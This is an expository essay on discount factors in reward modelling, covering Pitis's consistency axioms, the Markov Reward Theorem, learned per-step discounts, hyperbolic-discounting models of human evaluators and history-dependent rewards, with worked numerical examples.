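A fixed discount rate subtracts more for postponing a plan worth 80 than for postponing one worth 70, but the company loses 10 points either way. The model can correct for this only by giving halfway months a higher reward.

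The model can reproduce every utility in the table if each kind of month has its own discount factor. For the old database, we need 50 = r + 50γ and 60 = r + 70γ, so r = 25 and γ = 0.5. The same method gives r = 0 and γ = 0.875 for halfway months. A factor of 0.9 works for all the other months.

### From consistency to a varying rate

Pitis states his axioms for *prospects*, each of which pairs a situation with a policy (a rule for choosing actions from then on). He assumes that preferences between prospects do not depend on the date or on earlier history, so the description of the situation must include everything that matters. Four of his seven axioms come from expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed for choices between gambles. A fifth makes the agent indifferent between policies that differ only in situations it will never reach. Another, horizon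 continuity, requires that the utility of following a policy for n steps approach the utility of following it forever as n grows.

The argument relies mostly on the remaining axiom, *dynamic consistency*. Suppose an agent is about to take action *a* in situation *s* and is comparing two policies to follow afterwards. The axiom requires the agent to prefer the first policy before acting if and only if it prefers that policy after acting but before learning the outcome. The agent need not prefer the first policy in every situation the action might lead to.

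The discount factor follows from this in a few lines. Before the action, the agent ranks all possible continuations, including gambles between them. After the action, it must rank them in the same order. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, two utility scales that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero point and their unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. So there are numbers R(s,a) and γ(s,a), the second of them positive, with

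$$V(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}[V(\text{next})].$$

The reward shifts the zero point, and the discount factor changes the unit. The unit need not change by the same proportion at every step. Koopmans's separability condition would require that, but it fails here because exchanging one step for another can change the weight of everything that comes later.

The argument also allows γ(s,a) to exceed 1. The economists Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein had derived similar equations and concluded that the factor can never exceed 1, because repeating the same step before something valuable would then make utility grow without limit. Pitis replies that such repetition may be impossible. In chess, for example, White cannot play e4 on every move, so nobody needs a preference about such a game. In a variant of the cliff example, an agent that tries to stay on the high path slips to the middle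 path half the time, and the discount factor for trying is 1.2. If the agent keeps trying and jumps to the low path after slipping, its utility satisfies U = 25 + 1.2(½U + ½·80), so U = 182.5. The chance of slipping reduces the effective weight on another attempt to 0.6. A factor above 1 is therefore acceptable for a while if the agent discounts in the long run, as horizon continuity requires.

### What a fixed rate still gets right

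Pitis also proves a result in favour of the fixed rate. The standard model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process or MDP, combines a reward that depends on the current situation and action with one constant γ. For any γ below 1, there is exactly one such model in which the best policy remains the best and every action, if followed by the best policy, has its true utility. Pitis calls it the "optimizing MDP". Its rewards are

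$$R(s,a) = U^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[U^*(\text{next})],$$

where U* is the true utility of a situation or action when the agent behaves optimally afterwards. The right-hand column of the table comes from this model. It is correct about migrating at once and about waiting a month first, and wrong only about never migrating.

This matters because an agent may never find the best policy. Suppose an agent has learned to start a migration but not to finish it. The company would want it to leave the old database alone. But the fixed-rate model assigns −20 to starting and staying halfway and −30 to leaving the old database alone, so training would push the agent towards the worse outcome. Pitis shows that the agent's shortfall in true utility is a linear function of its shortfalls in the model, and that both are zero when it behaves optimally. Until it does, a policy with a smaller shortfall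 in the model can have a larger shortfall in true utility.

This problem especially affects reward models because evaluators mostly compare flawed attempts and seldom see optimal behaviour. Flawed attempts are the cases in which a fixed-rate model can get the ranking wrong.

### The Markov Reward Theorem

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which preferences it is true of. They consider preferences over histories, meaning finite sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. Their first four axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's:

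- *Completeness*: of any two gambles, the evaluator prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

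These four are enough for a reward of a sort. A developer can define the reward for a step as the utility that the step adds to the history so far, and the rewards then add up correctly with no discount at all. But such a reward may depend on everything that has happened. *Temporal γ-Indifference*, the fifth axiom, makes it depend on the current step alone. Write t·A for step *t* followed by A. For every step *t* there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, with *p* = 1/(1+γ(t)) and for all A and B,

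$$p\,(t\cdot A) + (1-p)\,B \;\sim\; p\,(t\cdot B) + (1-p)\,A.$$

Each side is a gamble with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*. Putting step *t* first multiplies the strength of the preference between A and B by γ(t). If γ(t) = 1, both gambles are coin flips, and the evaluator does not mind whether A or B comes after step *t*.

For a month on the old database, γ was 0.5, so the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. Let A be migrating at once, worth 70, and let B be keeping the old database, worth 50. The left-hand gamble gives a 2/3 chance of A after a month, worth 60, and a 1/3 chance of B now. The right-hand gamble gives a 2/3 chance of B after a month, still worth 50 because the month changes nothing, and a 1/3 chance of A now. Both gambles have an expected utility of about 56.7.

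The theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a reward r(t) and a discount factor γ(t) for each step such that

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

for every history *h*, the empty history has utility 0, and the evaluator always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. To derive the equation from the axioms, take B to be the empty history and define r(t) as the utility of step *t* alone. The fifth axiom then reduces to the equation. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

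The preferences determine γ(t), and they determine the reward up to its scale. In the previous section, Ana and Ben discounted at different rates but agreed on every choice between single dated rewards. When the choices include gambles and sequences, different discount rates can no longer fit the same preferences. These choices would show whether an evaluator discounts at a constant rate, only at certain steps, or not at all, and an engineer who then chose another γ would be changing the goal. The theorem also covers the usual case in reward modelling, where the preferences belong to a designer who may observe more than the agent does.

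*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) derives almost the same equation from a simpler condition, memorylessness, which means that what happened before a situation does not affect how the evaluator ranks the continuations from it. Under this condition, each step has a reward and a positive multiplier, which may exceed 1. An ordinary undiscounted sum requires a stronger condition, additivity, under which the parts of a course of action can be improved independently.

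The difference matters when evaluators compare short clips. Suppose two ways of starting a task lead to the same situation. The first earns a reward of 5 and multiplies later reward by 0.2, while the second earns 4 and multiplies later reward by 1. The first is better if the clip ends there, but if work worth 10 follows, the first totals 7 and the second 14. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh therefore warn that an ordinary reward function may not capture preferences that violate additivity.

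### Preferences that no step-by-step discount can fit

Some reasonable preferences cannot be expressed even with a varying discount factor. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of courses of action. For each kind, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express. One is "always move in the same direction" in a grid where the agent knows only its position.

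An evaluator might accept either tabs or spaces in a program's two files, as long as both files match. Whether tabs or spaces should earn more in the second file then depends on the first, so a reward for the second file that ignores the first cannot represent this preference. Adjusting γ doesn't help, because multiplying by γ can weaken a preference between continuations but not reverse it. Bowling and colleagues confirm that preferences of this type violate Temporal γ-Indifference. As with the wine drinker, the remedy is to include the earlier choice in the description of the situation.

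Abel and colleagues generated random tasks, each defined as a set of acceptable policies, in small environments that typically had four situations and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of these tasks could not be expressed with any reward. They also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. But even when a task can be expressed in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them, which is a problem for developers who want to reuse a reward model.

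### Learning a discount for each step

The mathematics for training an agent with varying discounts already exists. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, lets γ depend on the situation, the action and the next situation, and defines the return as

$$G = r_0 + \gamma_0 r_1 + \gamma_0\gamma_1 r_2 + \dots$$

A discount factor of 0 marks the end of a task, so finite and endless tasks fit the same formula. White's purpose was practical, and her taxi example shows how much the placement of a discount matters. A simulated taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. It is penalized for every move and penalized more for turns, especially with the passenger aboard. With a factor of 0.1 at the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, the taxi completed the trip with a total penalty of 7.7. With a factor of 0 at the pickup, it ignored which way it would be facing afterwards,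 and the total penalty was 8. When White attached the zero to the situation of having the passenger at the pickup point, rather than to the act of picking up, the taxi stayed near that point and never delivered anyone, because returning there wiped out all future penalties.

A reward modeller who accepted Pitis's argument would train a network to output a reward and a discount factor at each step, then put each clip's discounted total into the Bradley-Terry formula. In the example from the first section, clip A had rewards of 1, 0 and 2, and clip B had 1, 1 and 0, which gave A a 73% chance of winning. If the second step of clip A had a discount factor of 0.5, A's total would fall from 3 to 2 and its chance of winning to 50%.

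But rewards of 1, 0 and 1 without a discount would give the same total. To tell the two apart, the developer has to show the same step with different continuations. The discount factor on a clip's last step doesn't affect the total, so very short clips contain little information about discounting. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that compares having a step once with having it twice, using gambles to measure the utilities. If the step is worth 10 once and 19 twice, its factor is 19/10 − 1 = 0.9. The algorithm works through every distinct combination of observation and action, which is feasible in a toy world but not for a language agent, because each of its steps is a new piece of text.

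No published method appears to learn both numbers for each step from human judgements. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) comes close technically, but it learns a discount factor γ between 0.900 and 0.999 for each situation from the agent's own returns. The obvious training method failed because γ multiplies the estimate that the system checks it against, so the network could reduce its error by lowering γ almost everywhere. A different training target fixed this. On a simulated humanoid, the score rose to about 6,908, from 5,371 with γ fixed at 0.99, and fixing γ at the learned average did worse than letting it vary. In a four-week trial with about a million users of the delivery company JD Logistics, the method also produced more orders from coupon recommendations at the same level of subsidy. These gains show that varying γ can improve training, but they are not evidence about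 how anyone values time. Fitting γ to human comparisons would at least avoid the original failure, since the target would be a person's answer instead of the system's own estimate.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) use several experts' behaviour to infer a shared reward and a separate discount factor for each expert. They find that more reward functions fit the same behaviour when the discount factors are unknown. Allowing a different factor at every step, rather than one per expert, would let far more reward functions fit.

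Pitis also points out that the discount factors depend on how finely one divides time, and that small errors in them matter. For example, raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant endless income by over 10%. He suggests it may be easier to ask people about long-run accumulated effects than about individual factors.

### Objections to the axioms

An evaluator may have no view on whether a faster agent is better than a more careful one, which is different from thinking them equally good. A form that forces a choice will record a preference anyway. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge the distinction and note that Robert Aumann developed utility theory without completeness in 1962. Without completeness, though, the evaluator's preferences may no longer determine a single reward and discount. Continuity can also be disputed because it fails for anyone who would accept no loss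 of safety for any gain in speed. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for objectives that take strict priority over one another, and Pitis himself later argued that serving several objectives can require rewards that depend on history.

Independence fails for evaluators who set limits on averages. Suppose someone wants as many tasks done as possible, provided that the expected number of errors doesn't exceed one a week. Plan A completes 10 tasks with one error, and plan B completes 20 with two, so she chooses A. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the agent works at all. With A she expects 5 tasks and half an error, and with B she expects 10 tasks and one error. B now meets the limit, so she switches to B. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that their theorem does not cover some goals with constraints.

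The usual defence of independence is that the coin should make no difference, because the choice of plan is irrelevant if the agent does not work, and A is better if it does. The example supports this defence more than it first seems to, because once the coin has landed and the agent is about to start, the evaluator faces the original choice and wants A again. She has then abandoned plan B, which is the kind of reversal that advocates of consistency want to prevent. She could reply that she cares about the average over many weeks and will stick to B, but then her preferences depend on what might have happened as well as on what lies ahead.

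A broader objection is that people routinely violate these axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from behaving well in pursuit of it. That is a fair reply for a designer who can state her goals carefully, but it helps much less with a reward model, whose only evidence of the goal is the evaluators' quick and fallible judgements.

The objection closest to everyday practice is that evaluators looking at a finished course of action may judge either its result or the risk it took. Suppose an agent runs an untested script on a live database and nothing breaks. One evaluator approves because the result was good. Another marks it down because the script could have destroyed the data. Pitis raises this problem against learning from preferences over trajectories, and it is why he defines his axioms for prospects, in which all the uncertainty still lies ahead. He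 admits that people have no obvious way to express preferences between such abstract objects. If the second evaluator's mark becomes the reward for running the script, and the agent's environment also penalises real data loss, training counts the risk twice. Showing evaluators several runs of the same policy side by side might help, since they would then see the rare disasters.

Evaluators may also judge a clip by where it seems to be heading. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) analyses three accounts of how evaluators judge clips: by the total reward within the clip, by regret at falling short of the best behaviour, or by the change in expected return. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes a partial remedy, comparing only clips that end in the same situation, so that the evaluator's estimate of what comes next cancels out. In simulations,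 this made learning the reward faster. But if discounts vary, the value of the shared ending is multiplied by the product of the discount factors along each clip, so it cancels only if the two products are equal. Researchers could test whether the products differ, without using gambles, by showing an evaluator two clips with the same ending and varying what she is told will follow. If her choice changes, and she is judging the whole course of action, she weights the future differently after each clip.

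## The case for modelling evaluators as hyperbolic discounters

Pitis's ideal evaluator may discount a week of testing more heavily than a week of waiting, but she never abandons a plan. Real people often do, and an algorithm that assumes otherwise can infer the wrong preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An algorithm that models her as rational apart from random slips may predict her next cigarette very well and still infer that she values smoking above her health. Evans and colleagues propose modelling how she actually discounts the future, so that the algorithm can attribute her smoking to impatience and recover her wish to quit.

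One can accept this without thinking that hyperbolic discounting is rational. Koopmans and Pitis ask what a reasonable evaluator would prefer. The proposal here is about how to read the judgements of someone who may not be reasonable. (Whether the pattern in the laboratory reflects a true preference is a separate dispute, which has its own section.)

### Steep at first, shallow later

The hyperbolic discount function is d(t) = 1/(1+kt), where a larger k means more impatience. At k = 1, with t in days, a one-day delay halves the value of something available now but reduces the value of something nine days away by only an eleventh. This difference produces preference reversals, as in the earlier choice between 10 and 15 points.

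Economists often use a simpler version, the quasi-hyperbolic or β-δ model, which treats only the present as special. It values a programme at

$$u(x_0) + \beta\,\left(\delta u(x_1) + \delta^2 u(x_2) + \dots\right).$$

With β = 0.81 and δ = 0.9, the first week of delay reduces a reward's value by 27%, and each further week reduces the remaining value by 10%.

Montiel Olea and Strzalecki (2014), in *Axiomatization and Measurement of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, show that the quasi-hyperbolic model gives up little of Koopmans's system. It keeps separability, as well as stationarity from the second period on. If two programmes share their first two weeks, removing the second week and bringing the rest forward leaves their ranking unchanged. If they share only the first week, removing it can change the ranking, because a week in which they differ then moves into the present.

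Together with some technical conditions, these axioms yield a sum in which the present has a utility function u and all later weeks share another function v, discounted by δ. The two functions can still differ, so an evaluator could care mostly about speed this week and mostly about accuracy in every later week. The β-δ model needs v to be β times u, and Montiel Olea and Strzalecki ensure this by comparing delays. In the example above, delaying an outcome from this week to next reduces its value as much as three ordinary weeks of delay, since 0.9³ = 0.729. The evaluator would therefore accept any exchange between next week and three weeks later that she would accept between this week and next. Their main axiom requires that some such match exist and hold whatever the outcomes at stake. If no single later week matches exactly, a set of later weeks will, provided that δ is at least one half.

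The same idea makes it possible to measure impatience without knowing the utility function. Ana and Ben showed that choices between single dated rewards cannot do this. Suppose an assistant offers either one hour of help now and two hours in each of weeks 2 and 3, or two hours now and one hour in each of those weeks. A β-δ evaluator takes the first offer if

$$\beta(\delta^2 + \delta^3)\,[u(2) - u(1)] > u(2) - u(1).$$

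The utility difference cancels, which leaves β(δ² + δ³) > 1. The experimenter then moves the two later weeks further away until the evaluator switches. With β = 0.81 and δ = 0.9, she switches when they reach weeks 5 and 6. The switching point puts bounds on β for any given δ, and similar choices that involve only future weeks put bounds on δ.

### The gym membership

These axioms describe choices made on a single day, and Montiel Olea and Strzalecki take no position on what happens the next day. Skalse and Abate (2025) show why that matters with a small example in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. An agent can go home for a reward of 0 or buy a gym membership for a reward of −1. If it buys the membership, it can still go home, or it can exercise for a reward of −16 and enjoy the benefits one step later for a reward of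 30. The discount function is d(t) = 1/(1+t).

At the start, buying and then exercising is worth

$$-1 - \tfrac{16}{2} + \tfrac{30}{3} = 1,$$

which beats going home. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth

$$-16 + \tfrac{30}{2} = -1,$$

and going home is better. Nothing about the gym has changed. The exercise has moved into the present, where it counts in full, while the benefits have gained much less from coming closer.

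Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways a hyperbolic discounter can act. A *resolute* agent keeps to the plan that was best at the start. A *naïve* agent makes a new plan at every step and wrongly assumes that it will carry the plan out. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will do later and chooses the best action given that prediction.

| Agent | At the start | With a membership | Value, judged from the start |
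|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Buys | Exercises | 1 |
| Naïve | Buys | Goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home | Would go home | 0 |

With exponential discounting, the three always coincide. If γ is above about 0.59, the agent buys and exercises, and if γ is lower, it goes home at once. No value of γ makes it buy a membership and leave it unused. If a person does that, a learner that assumes exponential discounting must either treat it as a random error or wrongly infer, as in the smoker example, that she enjoys owning memberships.

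Skalse and Abate prove that all three kinds of policy exist in any task that is certain to end. A resolute agent may need to know how long the task has been running, because it may reach the same situation early or late and its original plan may treat the two cases differently. Agents of the other two kinds can act on the current situation alone. The same task can have several sophisticated policies that assign different values to the same actions, because when a later self is indifferent between two actions, its choice between them can matter a great deal to the earlier self.

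### Inferring values and impatience together

Evans and colleagues turn this into a method of inference. Their simulated people walk around a small grid of streets looking for lunch. Alice, who is naïve, sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route but goes into a donut shop on the way. Beth, who is sophisticated, wants the same things but takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The model gives a person utilities for the restaurants, beliefs about which are open, a discount strength k and a level of randomness. Each restaurant has one utility on arrival and another a step later, which is how a donut can be tempting from nearby. Ignoring uncertainty about the streets, the expected utility of action *a* in situation *s*, seen from a delay of *d* steps, is

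$$EU_d(s,a) = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[EU_{d+1}(s',a')\right],$$

where s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. The probability of choosing an action grows exponentially with its expected utility, much as in the Bradley-Terry model. Alice and Beth differ only in how they predict a′. Alice imagines a later self that still sees things from her present distance, so she uses delay d+1. Beth resets the delay to zero, because that is how her later self will actually decide.

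The algorithm learns from a person's behaviour by calculating how likely the observed walk would be under many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discount strength, randomness and planning type (which includes not discounting at all). It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each combination is. From Alice's walk it infers that she is either very erratic or naïve. If she is naïve, she must value the café more than the donut, or she would not have set out for the café, but not so much more that she could resist the donut. If the noodle shop on Beth's way is closed, her detour could also mean that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

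In the most telling case, a person eats at a donut shop on two days and at a vegetarian café on another day, when she takes a longer route. A learner that counts choices infers that she prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. In the first experiment, 120 people knew that the walker was familiar with the area and had seen her favour the café before. They rated highest the explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. In the second, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations, and they mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The model's top three explanations were the same, though the only other category was "other". In the third, 50 people saw the three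 days of lunches, and 54% of them thought the walker preferred the café.

That 54% is close to the model's 59%, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because the 54% is a share of people and the 59% is a degree of belief. The margin of error on the 54%, seven points either way, also includes an even split. The experiments measure agreement about a fictional walker, whose true preferences nobody can check. They do show that ordinary observers don't equate what someone chooses most with what she values most. Evans and colleagues name realistic settings and a better standard than human opinion as the next priorities. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that work of this kind assumes a person's way of choosing stays fixed over time.

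Alice also differs from the usual evaluator of a reward model. She has a donut in front of her, while someone paid to compare two finished transcripts gets no such immediate reward and has little reason to be tempted by the quicker one. The hyperbolic model probably matters most where feedback comes from users in the middle of their own tasks, who can accept a shortcut now and face the consequences later.

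### Hyperbolic weights as a response to risk

Not everyone agrees that hyperbolic weights are a bias. In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou suggested that people discount a delayed reward because it may vanish before it arrives, and that they do so hyperbolically because they don't know how large the risk is. A known, constant risk would give exponential weights. If the risk is unknown, a person should average over the possibilities. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out the formula:

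$$\int_0^\infty f(\lambda)\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+kt}.$$

Here λ is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the reward disappears, and f(λ) describes how plausible the person finds each rate. The equation holds when f(λ) = e^(−λ/k)/k, which makes low rates more plausible than high ones and gives an average rate of k.

Suppose a project is equally likely to be safe or to face a 50% chance of cancellation every week. It has a 75% chance of surviving the first week. Each week it survives makes it more likely to be safe, so its chance of surviving the next week rises to 83%, then 90%. An evaluator with no impatience would therefore still discount each additional week of delay less than the one before.

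*A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that Sozou's assumptions leave no role for a dislike of waiting. On this reading, the discount parameter k measures how much risk the evaluator expects, so a learner should treat it as part of her beliefs rather than her values. The agent then has no reason to discount on her behalf unless finished results can be lost in its environment, in which case that risk belongs in its model of the world, like the risk that somebody cancels a task. Developers could test this by offering an evaluator a choice between an earlier and a later result, guaranteeing both, and checking whether her preference for the earlier one fades, provided she believes the guarantee.

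But Sozou's account has trouble explaining the behaviour that made hyperbolic discounting famous. In an example from *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, most people in February would rather spend seven hours on a tax return on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but as 1 April approaches, they want to put it off. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that an unknown risk would produce "just the opposite". By late March the tax has not gone away, so the chance that it will by mid-April looks smaller than it did in February, and there is less reason to postpone.

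Uncertainty about risk can make an evaluator more patient as time passes. Suppose she is offered a reward of 10 in week 1 and another of 11.5 in week 2. Each may vanish independently, at a shared unknown rate that is equally likely to be 0 or 50% per week. At the start, their expected values are 7.5 and 7.19, so she prefers the earlier one. If both are still available in week 1, the probability that the rate is 50% falls from one half to one fifth. The later reward now has a 90% chance of lasting another week, which makes it worth 10.35, so she waits. If a single event would remove both rewards, she prefers the earlier one throughout. Neither case produces the reversal expected of a hyperbolic discounter, who plans to wait but then takes the earlier reward.

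The simulations in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) fit this analysis. The agent faces a risk of unknown size and must either spend its income or invest it. It spends at first and starts to invest once it has survived for a while. The agent becomes more patient with time and follows the plan it would have made at the start, although the paper calls this a preference reversal.

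Dasgupta and Maskin offer a different rational explanation, based on uncertainty about when a reward will come. A blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries are worth more but should ripen later, and either crop might ripen early. The bird starts with the blackberries, partly because they might ripen early. As days pass without ripe fruit, the chance of early ripening shrinks. This lowers the expected payoff more for the blackberries, because they are worth more, so at some point the raspberries become the better choice. The bird reverses its preference in favour of the smaller, sooner reward, and gains by doing so. Dasgupta and Maskin think evolution built such urges for typical situations, and that they lead people astray when the timing of rewards is unusual.

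An evaluator may ask for a thorough repair because the agent might finish it early, then ask for the quick patch after a week without news. If a learner treats this as impatience, it will hold her to a plan she had good reason to drop. To distinguish impatience from a reasonable change of mind, the learner needs to know what she expected and what she has since learned, and a record of her choices is not enough to show this.

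### Training an agent without a constant rate

Suppose a developer has learned a hyperbolic discount function and wants an agent to act on it. Ordinary reinforcement learning can misjudge plans in this case because it relies on the Bellman recursion, which values a situation as the reward now plus the discounted value of the next situation. In the gym example, a delay of one step halves a reward. Buying a membership has an immediate reward of −1, and exercising is worth −1 once the agent has the membership, so the recursion values buying and then exercising at −1 − ½ = −1.5. The correct value at the start is 1. The recursion gets this wrong because the value of exercising already includes a steep discount for the step between exercising and enjoying the benefits, and a hyperbolic discounter discounts that step much less from further away.

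Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, state the condition that fails. Let D(s,t) be the weight that an agent gives on date s to a reward on date t. The recursion needs

$$D(s,t) = D(s,u)\,D(u,t)$$

for every date u in between. With hyperbolic weights, D(0,2) is 1/3 but D(0,1)·D(1,2) is 1/4. The condition amounts to time consistency. Ko and Huh pair it with a second one, that the weight depends only on the delay, which is time invariance for the discount weights. Under mild assumptions, only exponential discounting satisfies both, as Strotz's argument would lead one to expect.

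If only the second condition fails, the recursion still works but the agent has to keep track of the date. This is also how to train a resolute agent, because a resolute agent never recalculates its weights from a new starting point. The method is to discount each step by the ratio of neighbouring weights in the original plan:

$$Q_t(s,a) = R(s,a) + \frac{d(t+1)}{d(t)}\,\max_{a'} Q_{t+1}(s',a').$$

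Here Q is the value of an action. In the gym example, the ratios are 1/2 and then 2/3. With a membership, exercising is now worth −16 + ⅔·30 = 4, so the agent exercises. At the start, buying is worth −1 + ½·4 = 1, which is the correct value.

Schultheis and colleagues derived the equivalent equation for continuous time and trained a neural network to solve it. They also found that the total discounted reward under 1/(1+kt) is infinite if rewards keep arriving forever and never fall below some positive level, because the weights shrink too slowly. For the total to be finite, either the function has to fall faster, as 1/(1+kt) does when raised to a power above 1, or the task has to end.

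*Decoupling Time and Risk* applies the resolute method to larger problems and corrects an earlier shortcut. In 2019, Fedus and colleagues noticed that a hyperbolic function is a weighted average of exponential ones. They had an agent learn values at many discount factors and averaged them with fixed weights. But fixed weights treat every step as the first, so the agent keeps making new plans. In the corrected version, the weight on each factor γ after t steps is proportional to its original weight times γ^t, which shifts the average towards higher discount factors as time passes. Sozou's evaluator does the same calculation when she revises her opinion of the risk after seeing the reward survive for t steps.

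The correction improved scores in 39 of 50 Atari games, by 18% in the median game and 40% on average, compared with an agent that used fixed weights and the same hyperbolic discount. An agent that knew the time but kept the fixed weights still scored lower than the corrected agent. So the gain came from keeping to one objective, and it is not evidence about which objective an evaluator would want the agent to keep to.

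A sophisticated agent is harder to train. In a small task that ends, one can work backwards. With a membership the agent would go home, so buying leads to −1 and it should not buy. But each earlier decision needs its own valuation of everything that follows, so they can't all use the same stored number. Ko and Huh avoid storing values. They first train a rough policy in a simulator. Then, at each decision, they simulate many futures, restarting the discounting from that moment, and measure how much a slight change in the current situation would add to the discounted total. The agent picks the action that does best by that measure. The result approximates an equilibrium, a policy that no momentary deviation would improve, as judged at the moment of the deviation.

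On an investment and spending problem with hyperbolic discounting, the method's average error in spending was 0.003, compared with 0.06 and 0.07 for two methods that solve equations for the whole problem, and 0.47 for PPO, a standard training algorithm. The method also performed well when the degree of impatience varied over time. Its main requirement is a simulator through which one can calculate derivatives. That requirement suits portfolios and robots, but an agent that edits files and reads error messages has no such simulator unless someone trains a model to simulate its environment.

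Schultheis and colleagues also run their method in reverse to infer a discount function from behaviour. When a person switches from one action to another, the two must be about equally good to her at that moment, so they look for the discount function that makes the two actions equal at every observed switch. In simulations, the estimates were close to the true parameters. But they assume the reward is known, and a reward modeller is trying to find it. Learning both is much harder, and Skalse and Abate prove that a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour generally doesn't pin down her reward well enough to determine what an agent with a different discount function should do.

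### Which judgement to serve

The main objection to the hyperbolic approach is that a learner could correctly infer the evaluator's rewards (−1, −16 and 30) and her discount function, and still be unable to determine whether to take her to the gym. She wants to go at the start but not an hour later. A perfect model of her impatience predicts both judgements, but doesn't show which one the learner should follow.

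Evans and colleagues in effect answer that the learner should recover the utilities and ignore the discounting. The undiscounted total for the gym is 13, so the agent takes her there. But this treats every preference for having things sooner as an error, and it can overrule every judgement she makes near the decision. If exercising had a reward of −28, the undiscounted total would still be positive, at 1. She would value the plan at −5 at the start, and exercising at −13 once she had the membership. She would approve of the plan only from 29 or more steps away. Ignoring the discount amounts to adopting the most distant view she could take. The β-δ model allows a compromise, setting β to 1 and keeping δ, but the developer must then believe that the extra weight on the present is a mistake and that the rest of the discounting is not.

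Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, considers a person with long-term rewards, which have a discount factor close to 1, and pleasures such as food, which lose value quickly with delay. The person starts discounting afresh each day, so pleasures disrupt plans whenever they are near. Armstrong first considers freezing the weights at today's values. This makes the agent consistent, but it soon gives pleasure almost no weight. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, pleasures lose almost 99% of their relative weight after twenty steps. Giving both kinds of reward the same discount factor instead makes distant pleasures count for far more in long-term plans than the person ever wanted.

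Armstrong also suggests looking at how people see themselves. Someone who regards her indulgences as sins may want an agent that removes them, while someone who regards them as quirks may want about as many as before, obtained more efficiently. The developer would then choose a reward more by the life it produces than by the terms in its formula. This seems closest to what a thoughtful friend would do, but it requires much more information than comparisons between clips provide.

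Replying to Armstrong, Vanessa Kosoy argues that freezing is correct by definition, because an agent that designs another agent does best, by its own current standards, to give the new one those same standards. This argument is sound for a person designing an agent for herself today. But it gives no reason to prefer today's standards to tomorrow's, and a reward model learns from judgements collected on many days. A frozen agent will make the gym-goer exercise if she gives her feedback before buying a membership, but take her home if she gives it afterwards, so its behaviour would depend on when the data was collected.

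Some evaluators supply better evidence themselves. Beth takes a longer walk to avoid the donut shop, and Strotz observed that people put money for Christmas into accounts they cannot easily draw on. When someone gives something up to restrain her later self, she shows that she takes the conflict seriously and which side she is on. But the earlier self makes that choice, and the later self might give something up to undo it. Regret is stronger evidence, because a smoker who regrets yesterday's cigarettes is judging after the temptation has passed. Developers could collect these judgements by asking users about a decision before it, during it and some time afterwards.

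A learner that assumes exponential discounting faces the same conflict but does not represent it. It fits one discount rate to all the judgements, so the side with more data prevails. The hyperbolic model at least keeps the two sides separate, so that someone can choose between them deliberately.

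## The case for rewards that depend on the whole history

Hyperbolic discounting still adds up the rewards from each step, but critics of time separability think the value of a step can depend on the steps around it. A reward model would then have to score a course of action as a whole, or at least keep track of some of it. Much of the critics' evidence comes from psychologists who asked people to judge sequences of events. In 2023, Pitis made a different kind of argument, showing that an agent needs memory to serve several objectives that are each discounted at a constant rate.

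### Dinners in sequence

People may want a good thing sooner when it is offered alone but last when it is part of a sequence, which conflicts with the idea that they discount the future. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked 95 Harvard undergraduates about dinners. Most of them preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one, and 80% of that group wanted a free French dinner in one month rather than two. But when the offer was a French dinner one month and a Greek dinner the other, 57% of the group put the French dinner last. At least 37% must therefore have given both answers. No set of weights on the two months can produce both answers from one person, since the nearer month would have to count for more in the first answer and less in the second.

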